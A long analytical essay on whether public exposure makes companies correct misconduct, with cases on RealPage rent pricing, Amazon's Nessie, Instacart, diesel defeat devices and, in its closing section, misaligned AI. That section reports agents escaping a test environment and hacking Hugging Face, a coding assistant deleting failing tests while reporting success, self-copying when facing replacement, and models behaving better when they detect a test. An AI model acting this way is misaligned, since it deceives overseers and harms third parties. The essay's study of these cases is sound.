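| Meetings of landlords | Keep pricing strategies and private market data out of the discussion | Discussion of how the products work |

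One exception covers buildings with less than two years of their own records. If the owner has no similar building whose data could be used instead, RealPage may use private data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys it carried out before 30 September 2024.

Suppose RealPage's software calculates a normal rent range of $1,800 to $2,200 for an apartment and can recommend up to 10% above it, or $2,420. Under the symmetry rule, RealPage must now let the landlord also allow recommendations up to 10% below the range, or $1,620. This removes the alleged tilt towards increases, but the range itself can still move up if every landlord nearby advertises a higher rent.

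RealPage says it had already made the most important change. Bisnow's *27 Firms Strike Deal In Rent-Fixing Class Action* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that since 2024 the software had not used one customer's private data to calculate recommendations for another. The company also maintained that its products had always been legal. If she is right about the date, RealPage changed its software while under investigation but before any court required it to. The judgment still matters because RealPage could now be held in contempt of court for reversing the change, whereas a company that reverses a voluntary change faces bad publicity.

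### Whether public data can still coordinate rents

Critics say the settlement addressed the data but not the price coordination. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who argued that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The law firm Taft reached a similar view of the practical effect in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, which told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual.

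Two invented buildings show how Hepner could be right. Each has 100 apartments and charges $2,000 a month, so each takes in $200,000.

- If one building raises its rent by 5% alone, 15 tenants leave, many of them for the other building. The landlord now collects 85 × $2,100, or $178,500, and has lost money.
- If both raise their rents by 5%, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go nearby, and each building loses only four. Each landlord collects 96 × $2,100, or $201,600, and has gained.

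A shared adviser could recommend the increase to both landlords using only their advertised rents. The increase is profitable because each landlord is confident that the other will follow. Private data helps because it shows whether a competitor is secretly offering discounts, but it isn't strictly necessary.

RealPage denies that its software works this way. It told ProPublica that the software gives more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. It also said that landlords who set prices by hand often call competitors to ask about their rents, which carries its own risk of collusion. Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports the company's argument that customers are entirely free to reject its recommendations, and that the software recommends decreases as well as increases. RealPage also blames high rents on a shortage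 of housing, which is a large part of the explanation.

Whether the fix removes the fault depends on what the software maximises. If it calculates the rent that earns one building the most, given what others charge, then using public listings is ordinary competition. If it calculates the rents that earn its customers the most as a group, then removing the private data partly treats a symptom rather than the cause. The judgment bars several features that allegedly aligned prices, but it does not forbid competitors from using the same software.

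New York's law goes further by restricting rent-setting software itself. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block it, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. A broad ban would prevent coordination through public data, but would also deprive landlords and tenants of any benefit from more accurate pricing.

### Separating efficiency from coordination

The best evidence on rents comes from the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. For an early draft of *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023), they combined records of when management companies adopted pricing software with data on rents and occupancy at 37,216 buildings from 2005 to 2019.

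Research on rent-setting software found that landlords who used it cut rents during the financial crisis and filled more apartments than other landlords in the same market. In the boom that began in 2013, they raised rents and accepted more vacancies. Software that helps a landlord respond to demand would produce both patterns.

But rents were also higher in markets where more landlords used the software, including at buildings that did not use it. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell whether the software was coordinating prices or correcting landlords who had been charging too little.

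In a later version, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) try to settle this with a model of how renters choose apartments. The model predicts one set of rents if each building maximises its own profit and another if buildings using the same software maximise their combined profit. They conclude that the combined-profit predictions fit the data better, and estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments.

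The result depends on the model. In work that PYMNTS carried, other economists, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, point out that a landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it for more next month. A landlord acting alone may therefore leave apartments empty for a while, so vacancies are weak evidence of collusion. They also argue that coordination gains landlords little when buildings are nearly full, because a full building cannot take in a competitor's tenants. This would explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small.

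Sharing information can also change prices without any collusion, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong will charge more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a model to separate this effect from that of coordination. If most of the rent increase came from landlords learning more about demand, the settlement's restriction on private data should lower rents in booms but might also slow rent cuts in recessions. If most of it came from coordination, the restriction will help only to the extent that coordination depended on private data.

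On balance, the evidence suggests there was some coordination before 2020. It doesn't show whether the fix worked, because the data end about five years before RealPage says it made its main change.

### Who can check the software now

The judgment provides for a monitor, whom the Justice Department selects and RealPage pays. For three years, extendable by 18 months, the monitor can inspect the code, read documents on how RealPage trains its models, and interview employees. That is much better access than outside auditors normally get. By reading the code, the monitor can establish whether a competitor's private data enters a recommendation, which nobody can tell from the rent alone.

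The court can also punish a violation if the Justice Department shows that the violation more likely than not occurred, a lower standard than courts usually require for contempt. If the department decides within five years that the judgment has not fully dealt with the alleged violations, it can ask the court for further remedies. That clause is valuable because nobody knows yet whether removing the private data was enough.

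The public will learn much less. The government generally may not release the monitor's reports outside the executive branch, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. Tenants, researchers and competitors will have to rely on the Justice Department to notice a problem and act on it.

Economists could still test this from outside by comparing rents before and after the change in cities where many landlords use the software and cities where few do. If the private data had been holding rents up, rents should fall more in the first group. The test would be imprecise, because new construction also lowers rents and RealPage's customers cluster in cities with fast-growing demand. For now, RealPage scores a 1 for correction on the 0–2 scale.

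### What renters lost and what they will get back

Renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 landlords. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totaling $359,925,000, according to Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. The largest payments come from Equity Residential ($56 million), Camden and Mid-America ($53 million each) and Greystar ($50 million). The settling defendants deny all wrongdoing, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

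The headline *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) suggests that the case is over, but Robins Kaplan, which represents the renters, says it continues against the remaining defendants, which do not include RealPage.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) estimated the overcharge in December 2024. CEA's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) puts it at $70 a month for each apartment priced with RealPage's software, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion for 2023. The calculation depends on how many tenants a landlord loses by charging more:

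1. If a single building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.79% of its demand. If every building does so, demand falls by only 1.93%. The appendix, CEA (2024), takes both figures from Calder-Wang and Kim.
2. The CEA drew a straight line between the two figures to find the loss for a group of landlords with a given share of the market. For a group with a quarter of the apartments, the loss would be about 4.08%.
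3. Under the textbook formula, a landlord's profit-maximising markup is 1 divided by that figure, as a share of the rent. This gives 1 / 4.79, or 20.9%, for a building acting alone, and 1 / 4.08, or 24.5%, for the group.
4. With the same costs, the higher markup raises the rent by about 5%.

The result differs slightly from the CEA's own 4% because this example uses a quarter as a round number. The method assumes that landlords using the software coordinate fully and calculates what that would cost, so it can't show that they did. The two estimates also aren't independent, because the CEA took its key figures from Calder-Wang and Kim. The CEA calls its total a lower bound because it leaves out renters in other buildings, whose landlords could raise rents too.

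| | White House estimate | Class settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $3.8 billion | $360 million |
| Period | 2023 only | October 2018 to November 2025 |
| Coverage | All apartments priced with RealPage's software | Renters in buildings licensed to use it, but only 41 defendants pay |
| Basis | A model that assumes coordination | A bargain without admission |

The settlements cover just over seven years and equal about 9.5% of the estimated overcharge for 2023. Using Calder-Wang and Kim's figure of $25 a month, the annual overcharge would be about $1.26 billion, and the settlements would equal 29% of it. If either annual overcharge had held for the whole period, renters would get back between 1% and 4% of what they lost, before lawyers' fees. This range is very rough, because rents and the number of apartments using the software changed, and other defendants may still pay.

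A low percentage doesn't prove that the landlords got away with anything, because settlements reflect the chance that the renters would have lost, which was substantial. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat the alleged arrangement as automatically illegal, partly because landlords had joined at different times and had not handed their pricing over completely to the software. The renters would therefore have had to prove that the harm to competition outweighed any benefits.

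The landlords score a 1 for penalty because nobody can compare what each paid with what it gained. Besides paying, they agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for use in competitors' recommendations. Multifamily Dive reports that RealPage does not expect these settlements to require changes to its products.

RealPage's own penalty is still undecided. A judge ruled in July 2026 that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines from the company but not damages for their residents, according to a timeline in Law360's *IN RE*. In the federal case, RealPage argues that its deal with the Justice Department leaves the other states with nothing to sue over. Those states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

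### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used a different kind of pricing tool, an algorithm known internally as Project Nessie, and switched it off when people were most likely to notice. The agency and a group of states sued the company over this and other practices in September 2023.

According to the complaint, Nessie identified products for which other online shops would probably match an Amazon price increase. Amazon raised the price, the other shops' software matched it, and Amazon kept the price high. Unlike RealPage's customers, the shops shared no private data and had not agreed to use the same tool. The FTC claims that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in additional profit.

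The FTC also alleges that Amazon paused Nessie during its Prime Day sales and the holiday shopping season, when the press and customers were paying more attention, and switched it back on afterwards. Amazon stopped using it in 2019, but the complaint cites a later message in which a senior executive suggested bringing it back.

Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterised Nessie. It says the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle allowed the FTC's claims to proceed, and he later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The allegation is still unproven. It is also legally uncertain, since companies are generally free to raise their own prices in the hope that others will follow.

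If the FTC is right about the pauses, they removed only the visible sign of the fault. Someone who checked prices only on Prime Day would have found nothing wrong, just as Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory tests. Checks on random dates would be harder to evade. But an outsider who saw Amazon raise a price and competitors follow could not tell whether Nessie or higher costs had caused the increase. Proving that Amazon has abandoned the tool for good would require access to its pricing systems.

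### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, made a change that is much easier to check. On 9 December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, published the results of a test in which 437 volunteers added the same groceries from the same shops to their online baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest.

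The differences came from experiments that some retailers ran with Instacart's pricing software to learn how much shoppers would pay. Instacart said it assigned prices at random and did not use personal data. The volunteers' results neither confirmed nor refuted this, because they showed that prices differed but not how the software chose who saw which price.

On 22 December, 13 days after the report, Instacart ended the tests and said retailers could no longer use its software to run them. This fixed the fault if the fault was showing people different prices for the same item in the same shop at the same time. Retailers can still charge more on Instacart than in their shops, and different amounts at different branches.

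Ending the tests probably cost Instacart little, because it earns most of its money from delivery fees, retailers' commissions and advertising. Publicity may not have been the only reason for the change, since Reuters had reported on 17 December that the FTC was investigating the pricing software. A day after that report, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million to settle separate FTC allegations about its advertising of free delivery, refunds and free trials. That payment was not a penalty for the price tests, and charging different customers different prices is not necessarily illegal.

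Instacart scores a 1 for correction based on its announcement alone. That could rise to a 2 if a few dozen volunteers filled the same baskets again and all found the same prices. Unlike RealPage's monitor, they would not need the company's permission or code.

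## Why some corrections last and others lapse

Volunteers could repeat the Instacart test in five years, but only if somebody still cared enough to organise it. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), argued that public interest in a problem seldom lasts that long. He described five stages:

1. **Before the public notices.** The problem exists and some experts are alarmed.
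2. **Alarmed discovery.** A dramatic event makes people aware of the problem and confident that someone can solve it quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the problem.
4. **Declining interest.** Some people get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue replaces this one.
5. **Afterwards.** Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created during the second stage almost always survive and often have some effect.

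Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts a minority, benefits a majority or a powerful few, and isn't exciting. Emissions cheating fits well because the extra nitrogen oxides do most harm to people with lung disease, drivers get more power or better mileage, and exhaust rarely interests television viewers.

His example of an agency that survived was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the US government's War on Poverty. Congress replaced the office within three years of the article, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, continued for decades after that.

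The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how sudden disasters affect policy. His cases in *After Disaster* were earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, according to the publisher's summary. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, it affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

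Such events can produce changes that last after public attention fades. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But many disasters change nothing, and a single event is usually not enough. Even a new law may only put more money into existing programmes. The opportunity for change lasts about as long as the press and public are watching, which favours solutions officials have already drafted.

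### Fifty years of defeat devices

In 1973 Volkswagen was selling vans and station wagons in the United States with switches that turned off some pollution controls in cold weather, similar to the later thermal windows in the London case. The EPA had told carmakers in 1972 to report such devices. According to Gardella and Brunker, Volkswagen did not acknowledge that about 25,000 vehicles had the switches until it had reported similar devices in its 1974 models and the EPA had refused to certify those models. Volkswagen paid $120,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. A spokesman said the complaint concerned the company's paperwork, not the devices.

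Further enforcement followed against General Motors in 1995 and against Ford and Honda in 1998, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). The Independent puts the General Motors settlement at $45 million.

The largest case before 2015 involved trucks. In October 1998 seven manufacturers, including Cummins, settled allegations about 1.3 million diesel engines. The official test imitated city driving. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the EPA claimed that the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds, which raised their emissions. The companies denied polluting illegally, and Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports their complaint that the agency had known about the practice.

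Cummins settled again in January 2024. The Justice Department's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees* describes a $1.675 billion civil penalty, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, over alleged defeat devices in Ram pickup trucks. Cummins also had to recall more than 600,000 trucks. The company did not admit wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith.

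| Settled | Company | Vehicles or engines | Payment | Payment per vehicle | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Volkswagen | About 25,000 | $120,000 | About $5 | No admission |
| 1995 | General Motors | Over 470,000 | $45 million, including repairs | Under $100 | Settled |
| 1998 | Seven engine makers | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | $64 | Settled; companies denied the allegations |
| 2017 | Volkswagen | Under 600,000 | $4.3 billion | Over $7,000 | Admitted |
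| 2024 | Cummins | Over 600,000 | $1.675 billion | Under $2,800 | No admission |

The early penalties were too small to deter much. Volkswagen's 1974 payment was only about $30 per vehicle in 2024 dollars. In 1998, a 1% improvement in mileage would have saved the owner of a truck that burned 15,000 gallons a year about $150 a year, so an engine maker had a lot to gain from a fuel-saving mode, and the penalty was $64 per engine. The rest of the diesel settlement was more demanding. According to EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*, the seven companies would spend over $1 billion in total. They also had to meet the 2004 emission standards 15 months early.

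Small penalties can't be the whole explanation. The alleged Cummins devices were in trucks from model years 2013 to 2019, so if the allegations are true, the company kept selling them for several years after Volkswagen's enormous losses became public. By then, removing a hidden device from new trucks might have prompted regulators to ask about the old ones.

A better explanation for Volkswagen's return to the practice is that regulators tightened testing only for the part of the industry they had caught. After the 1998 settlements, the EPA adopted a rule that made truck-engine manufacturers measure emissions on the road. Cars still had to pass only laboratory tests. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that the agency missed Volkswagen's device partly because it relied on those tests and partly because diesel cars were too small a share of the market to seem worth extra scrutiny.

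The record also overstates how often companies cheated, since a device can be illegal because a company made a poor design decision or failed to disclose the device. The two-decade gap between the cases of the 1970s and 1995 may mean that carmakers behaved well, or that nobody was looking closely.

Downs was right that some effects of public attention outlast it. The 1998 settlements led engineers at West Virginia University to develop portable equipment for measuring truck exhaust. The university's experience with that equipment helped it test the Volkswagens in 2013, many years after public interest in the truck scandal had faded.

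The 2015 scandal fits Birkland's definition less well. Regulators had known about the road results for over a year when the public found out, and the harm was spread across whole countries. The scandal still changed policy, in Europe partly because a solution was nearly ready.

### Europe's on-road test

In 2011, the European Commission's researchers published road tests showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limit allowed. Officials then spent four years designing an on-road test, and national governments approved the first part in May 2015, four months before the EPA accused Volkswagen. Work on the test therefore began before the scandal, which increased the pressure to decide how strict the test would be.

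The governments chose a weaker limit than the Commission had proposed. The laboratory limit for a diesel car was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. For road tests, regulators multiply this limit by a "conformity factor", originally meant to allow for measurement error and give companies time to adapt.

| New models from | Factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
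| January 2020 | 1.5, later 1.43 | 120, later 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the factors. The EU's General Court annulled them in 2018, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case. The permitted level still fell by almost half between 2017 and 2023, eight years after the scandal broke.

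In the on-road emissions test, a car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through city streets, country roads and a motorway. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't simply recognize the test by matching the drive to a stored curve of time and distance, as Volkswagen's did.

The measured improvement is large. In 2017 Germany's environment agency estimated that the latest diesel cars on the road, approved before the new test applied, emitted an average of 507 mg/km, more than six times the laboratory limit. ADAC, a German motoring club, later found in tests that diesels approved under the on-road rules emitted 76% less than those from the generation just before. Applied to the agency's average, that reduction would give about 120 mg/km. This is only a rough estimate because the two organisations measured differently. Stricter laboratory tests and the threat of city driving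 bans probably also contributed to the fall.

A second check applies after cars go on sale. Since September 2020, EU countries have had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. The Commission can also order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

On the 0–2 scale, Europe's new diesel cars score a 2 for both correction and duration. But the emissions test excludes extreme cold and high mountains, where a manufacturer could still let emissions rise, and it does nothing about older diesels already on the road.

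### American carmakers and American mechanics

The United States also tested carmakers more thoroughly after 2015. The EPA began "special testing", which uses altered laboratory cycles, new cycles and portable instruments on the road. The Inspector General found in 2018 that the testing had caught other manufacturers, but recommended that the agency formalise its role. Guillén (2026) recounts in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* that the first Trump administration brought major civil cases against Fiat Chrysler and Daimler.

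That administration also went after aftermarket tampering, which is different from a carmaker's use of a defeat device. The carmaker installs its device at the factory and hides it from regulators to get permission to sell the vehicle. In aftermarket tampering, an owner or mechanic later alters an approved vehicle that may have been legal until then. The two are easy to confuse because US authorities also call the parts and software sold for tampering "defeat devices."

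Tampering with a diesel truck usually takes two steps. A mechanic "deletes" the emission controls by removing or blocking them. The truck's onboard diagnostic system would detect this and turn on a warning light, so someone "tunes" the software to keep the light off.

The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the emissions controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over a decade, nearly as many vehicles as Volkswagen sold in the United States with emissions-cheating software.

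On 21 January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over tampering with emissions software and to drop pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations.

### The legal argument over tampering

The Clean Air Act's vehicle provisions impose only civil penalties for tampering. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors had relied on another section, which makes it a felony to tamper with a "monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" under the act. They argued that a truck's diagnostic system is such a device.

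Tracy Coiteux, who co-owned a repair shop in Washington State, challenged this after a jury convicted her. Manufacturers have to install a diagnostic system, but the *USA v Coiteux appellate brief* (2025) argues that the act does not require anyone, including the manufacturer or the owner, to keep it working. Her lawyers also argued that "monitoring device" refers to equipment that measures pollution from factories and power plants, while a truck's system only detects faults.

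Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) adds the argument that it would be strange for Congress to have made it a felony to switch off the warning light when removing the emission controls, which causes the pollution, is only a civil offence.

Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed in an internal memo that CBS News reviewed. They found "multiple respects" in which the law requires someone to maintain these systems, and argued that Congress wanted vehicles to stay clean in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. The trial judge in Coiteux's case had accepted the prosecutors' reading, and federal judges in Missouri and Virginia followed.

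Blanche issued his order before any appeals court had ruled. Andy Mergen, a former Justice Department appellate lawyer, told CBS News that the order was "essentially a confession of error" in a case the department had won at trial. He also questioned whether officials had reviewed it rigorously enough.

The argument about structure is a good one, and if it is right, some people went to prison for something that was never a crime. That is a reason to let the appeals court decide, but the department didn't wait. President Trump's own explanation was political. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he pardoned nine people convicted of tampering-related crimes and called their convictions part of the "Weaponization and Stupidity" of the Biden years. One of the nine, Aaron Rudolf, was linked to the sale or installation of more than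 250,000 devices.

### What remains of enforcement

Tampering is still illegal. Roberts and Lockridge (2026), in *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes*, note that civil penalties can reach tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle and that California and other states still enforce their own rules. The January order concerns tampering with diagnostic systems, so prosecutors could probably still charge a carmaker with fraud or false statements if it deceived regulators as Volkswagen did.

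The threat of prison is what has mostly gone. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) gives the EPA's totals for its campaign against tampering in the fiscal years 2020 to 2023:

| | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 172 | 17 |
| Penalties | $55.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Average penalty | $323,000 | $329,000 |
| Prison time | None | 54 months in total |

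Average penalties were almost identical, so the government could in principle collect about as much money through civil cases alone. But a shop owner can treat a civil penalty, unlike a prison sentence, as a business expense.

Civil enforcement also needs lawyers. *Staff exodus, case gridlock* (King, 2026) found that at least 140 of the roughly 400 lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left in the first year of Trump's second term, including about half of those in the main civil enforcement section. That section imposed $15.1 million in penalties in 11 months, compared with $1.88 billion the year before. The earlier total probably includes the Cummins settlement, but penalties fell by more than 90% even without it. These figures cover all kinds of pollution, but PEER's *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions defeat devices* reports that the department filed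 only one civil settlement under the Clean Air Act in the first year of Trump's second term.

In July 2026 the EPA proposed another change. Many diesel trucks lose power when they run out of the urea fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, which forces drivers to refill. The proposal would end this power loss but keep the emission limit. Eight environmental groups that oppose the proposal calculated in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles from 2027 to 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. The 2% figure is an assumption. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*, reports the industry's view that truckers and parts makers needed clearer and more workable rules.

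Nobody has yet measured whether tampering has increased since January.

### What keeps a correction in force

The main difference between Europe's emissions test and America's prosecutions is that the test applies automatically, while a prosecution happens only if an official decides to bring it. A manufacturer can't sell a new model in the EU until the car passes, even if politicians have lost interest in the Volkswagen scandal.

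| Correction | If nobody acts | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| European on-road test | Every new model still has to pass | Governments and EU institutions change the law |
| EPA's special testing | It stops | Managers assign the staff elsewhere |
| Criminal cases over tampering | They stop | One official issues a memo |
| US airline display rules | They expired in 2004 | Already ended |
| RealPage's monitor | The term runs out after three years | The Justice Department does not extend it |
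| Meta's stricter moderation before 2025 | It continues | The company changes its policy |

Expiry dates can be useful because they force officials to ask whether a rule is still needed, and the airline rules may have outlived their purpose. But expiry dates also require a correction's supporters to win the argument again, often after the public has lost interest. The EPA's campaign against tampering also had a fixed term. It ended in September 2023, under President Biden, when the agency returned the work to its ordinary enforcement programme.

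Permanent staff can keep a check going in years when it gets little public attention, as CARB's engineers did when they retested the Volkswagens. They also remember the excuses companies have made before. Half of a legal team can leave in a year, and their replacements will need much longer to learn which companies have misled regulators.

Rivals help a correction last only if the misconduct harms them. Price-comparison sites pursued Google for more than a decade because they kept losing visitors while its ranking stayed the same. Carmakers had less reason to expose one another. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that competitors can all prefer a weak standard, though the Commission did not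 find that the agreement involved defeat devices.

A change of government doesn't automatically end a correction. Trump's first administration started the campaign against emissions tampering, and his second ended the criminal cases. One likely reason for the reversal is who benefited from the misconduct. Volkswagen's customers had paid for clean cars and felt cheated, so few of them would have campaigned to protect the company. Truck owners, by contrast, choose to have their emission controls disabled, and most people who breathe the exhaust don't know which truck it came from. The mechanics who went to prison for helping these owners had sympathetic customers, lawyers and senators.

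## Whether the same conditions apply to misaligned AI

In most of the cases so far, somebody wanted the software to do what it did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise the official test, and truck owners pay mechanics to disable their emission controls. A misaligned AI system does something its developer never wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a system as prone to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. One of its examples is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also counts mundane slips as misalignment, such as advice to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic.

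The hope that public detection would make developers correct misalignment rests on the same six premises as before, adapted slightly:

1. Outsiders can prove that a model is misaligned.
2. The misalignment breaks a rule.
3. Being caught costs the developer more than carrying on would earn.
4. Someone can withhold what the developer needs.
5. A real fix exists, and outsiders can check it.
6. The fix outlasts public attention and carries over to the next model.

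### A fault that nobody chose

The best argument for expecting exposure to work better on AI developers than it did on carmakers is that a developer usually gains nothing when its model misbehaves, whereas Volkswagen's cheating helped it sell cars. The developer's own customers are often the first victims. If a coding assistant deletes the tests that a program fails and then reports that the program works, customers find the bugs later and some of them switch to a competitor. The developer's own programmers probably use the assistant too. The company therefore has a reason to look for the fault before anyone exposes it, and little reason to defend it afterwards.

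A developer that wants a fix may still be unwilling to pay for it. By the earlier formula, a company carries on when the future gain plus the avoided cost of the fix exceeds the expected sanction. Suppose a fault in the assistant will cost its developer $60 million in lost customers over three years, so the "gain" from continuing is −$60 million. Fixing it would delay the next model by three months, which would cost $300 million in sales. Carrying on is then $240 million cheaper before sanctions, so the developer will do so unless it expects sanctions above $240 million. If the fix has only an even chance of working, it saves just $30 million on average, and the gap grows to $270 million.

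Customers may also fail to notice misalignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculates in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current models try to look as if they have performed well, sometimes at the expense of other aims. It attributes most of this to a patchwork of habits that did well in training and does not regard it as intentional sabotage. A customer who can't check the work has no reason to leave over this kind of fault, and a model that looks better than it is may even sell better for a while. In that respect, the developer's position is closer to Volkswagen's than it first appears.

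The lack of intent can also help a company avoid blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour and neglect managers' decisions risk helping the company defend itself. A developer chooses how to train a model, what to connect it to and how closely to watch it, just as a trucking company chooses how often to inspect its brakes, even though it doesn't intend them to fail.

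### Evidence in the developer's hands

A released model is easier to test than a car. Anyone with an account can ask it the same question a thousand times, so outsiders can often reproduce what it does. But the company can change the model between tests, as a search company can change its ranking, and it can keep its most capable models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them.

An incident at OpenAI illustrates the second problem. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It invited researchers from Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models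 reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that OpenAI decided who investigated, which dates they covered and what data they saw. Three people had six days to read well over a thousand long transcripts, and they had to leave much of the reading to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

OpenAI had already admitted the breach, so nobody had to prove it. The investigators were trying to establish why it happened and whether it could happen again, which an outsider can't do without access to the model.

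Tests raise a different difficulty because researchers often invent a scenario to see how a model behaves under temptation. For example, they might tell the model that its owner plans to replace it and give it a way to escape. If the model misbehaves, the developer can answer that the scenario prompted the behavior and that the model would never do this in actual use. Sometimes that answer is right. Researchers can check by changing one detail at a time. If a model copies itself to an outside server in 30 of 100 runs, and still does so in 25 of 100 after they rewrite the story and remove the hints, the wording probably isn't the cause.

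Good behaviour in a test can also mislead, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better there than it does elsewhere. Volkswagen's cars did this too, but a model may do it even if no engineer wrote code to make it do so.

Misbehaviour outside a staged scenario doesn't settle the argument either. The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had cheated to complete its task but had "not gone rogue". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames poor restrictions and argues that commentators believed the industry's hype. He also notes that METR's report did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Woodward and Higgins fairly criticise the word "rogue". But an agent that breaks into another company's computers to do well on a test is using means its developer would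 reject, which is misalignment whether or not the agent rebelled.

### Whether any rule forbids it

Few laws forbid misalignment as such, and such a law would be hard to write. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, whether a model is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. For example, a model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters does something its user wants but almost everyone else would reject.

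Existing laws mostly apply to what a misaligned model does, or to what its developer says about it. American anti-hacking law generally requires that someone meant to enter a computer without permission, so it is hard to apply when no person chose the target. Consumer protection law fits better. If a company advertises that its assistant never deletes files without asking, a few recorded deletions could show that the claim is false, regardless of intent. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the OpenAI incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, so officials evidently think their existing powers allow them to begin investigating.

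A duty to report serious misbehaviour would be easier to enforce than a ban on misalignment. A ban would also give developers a strong reason not to look for misbehaviour, because they would be breaking the law whenever their models misbehaved.

### Cost, leverage and rivals

Customers have more leverage over AI developers than Instagram's users have over Meta, because a programmer can switch coding assistants without losing touch with friends. But that leverage only helps with faults that customers suffer from and can see. If a developer uses a model only for its own research, it has no customers to lose over the model's faults, and American regulators have no equivalent of the certificate that CARB withheld from Volkswagen's 2016 models.

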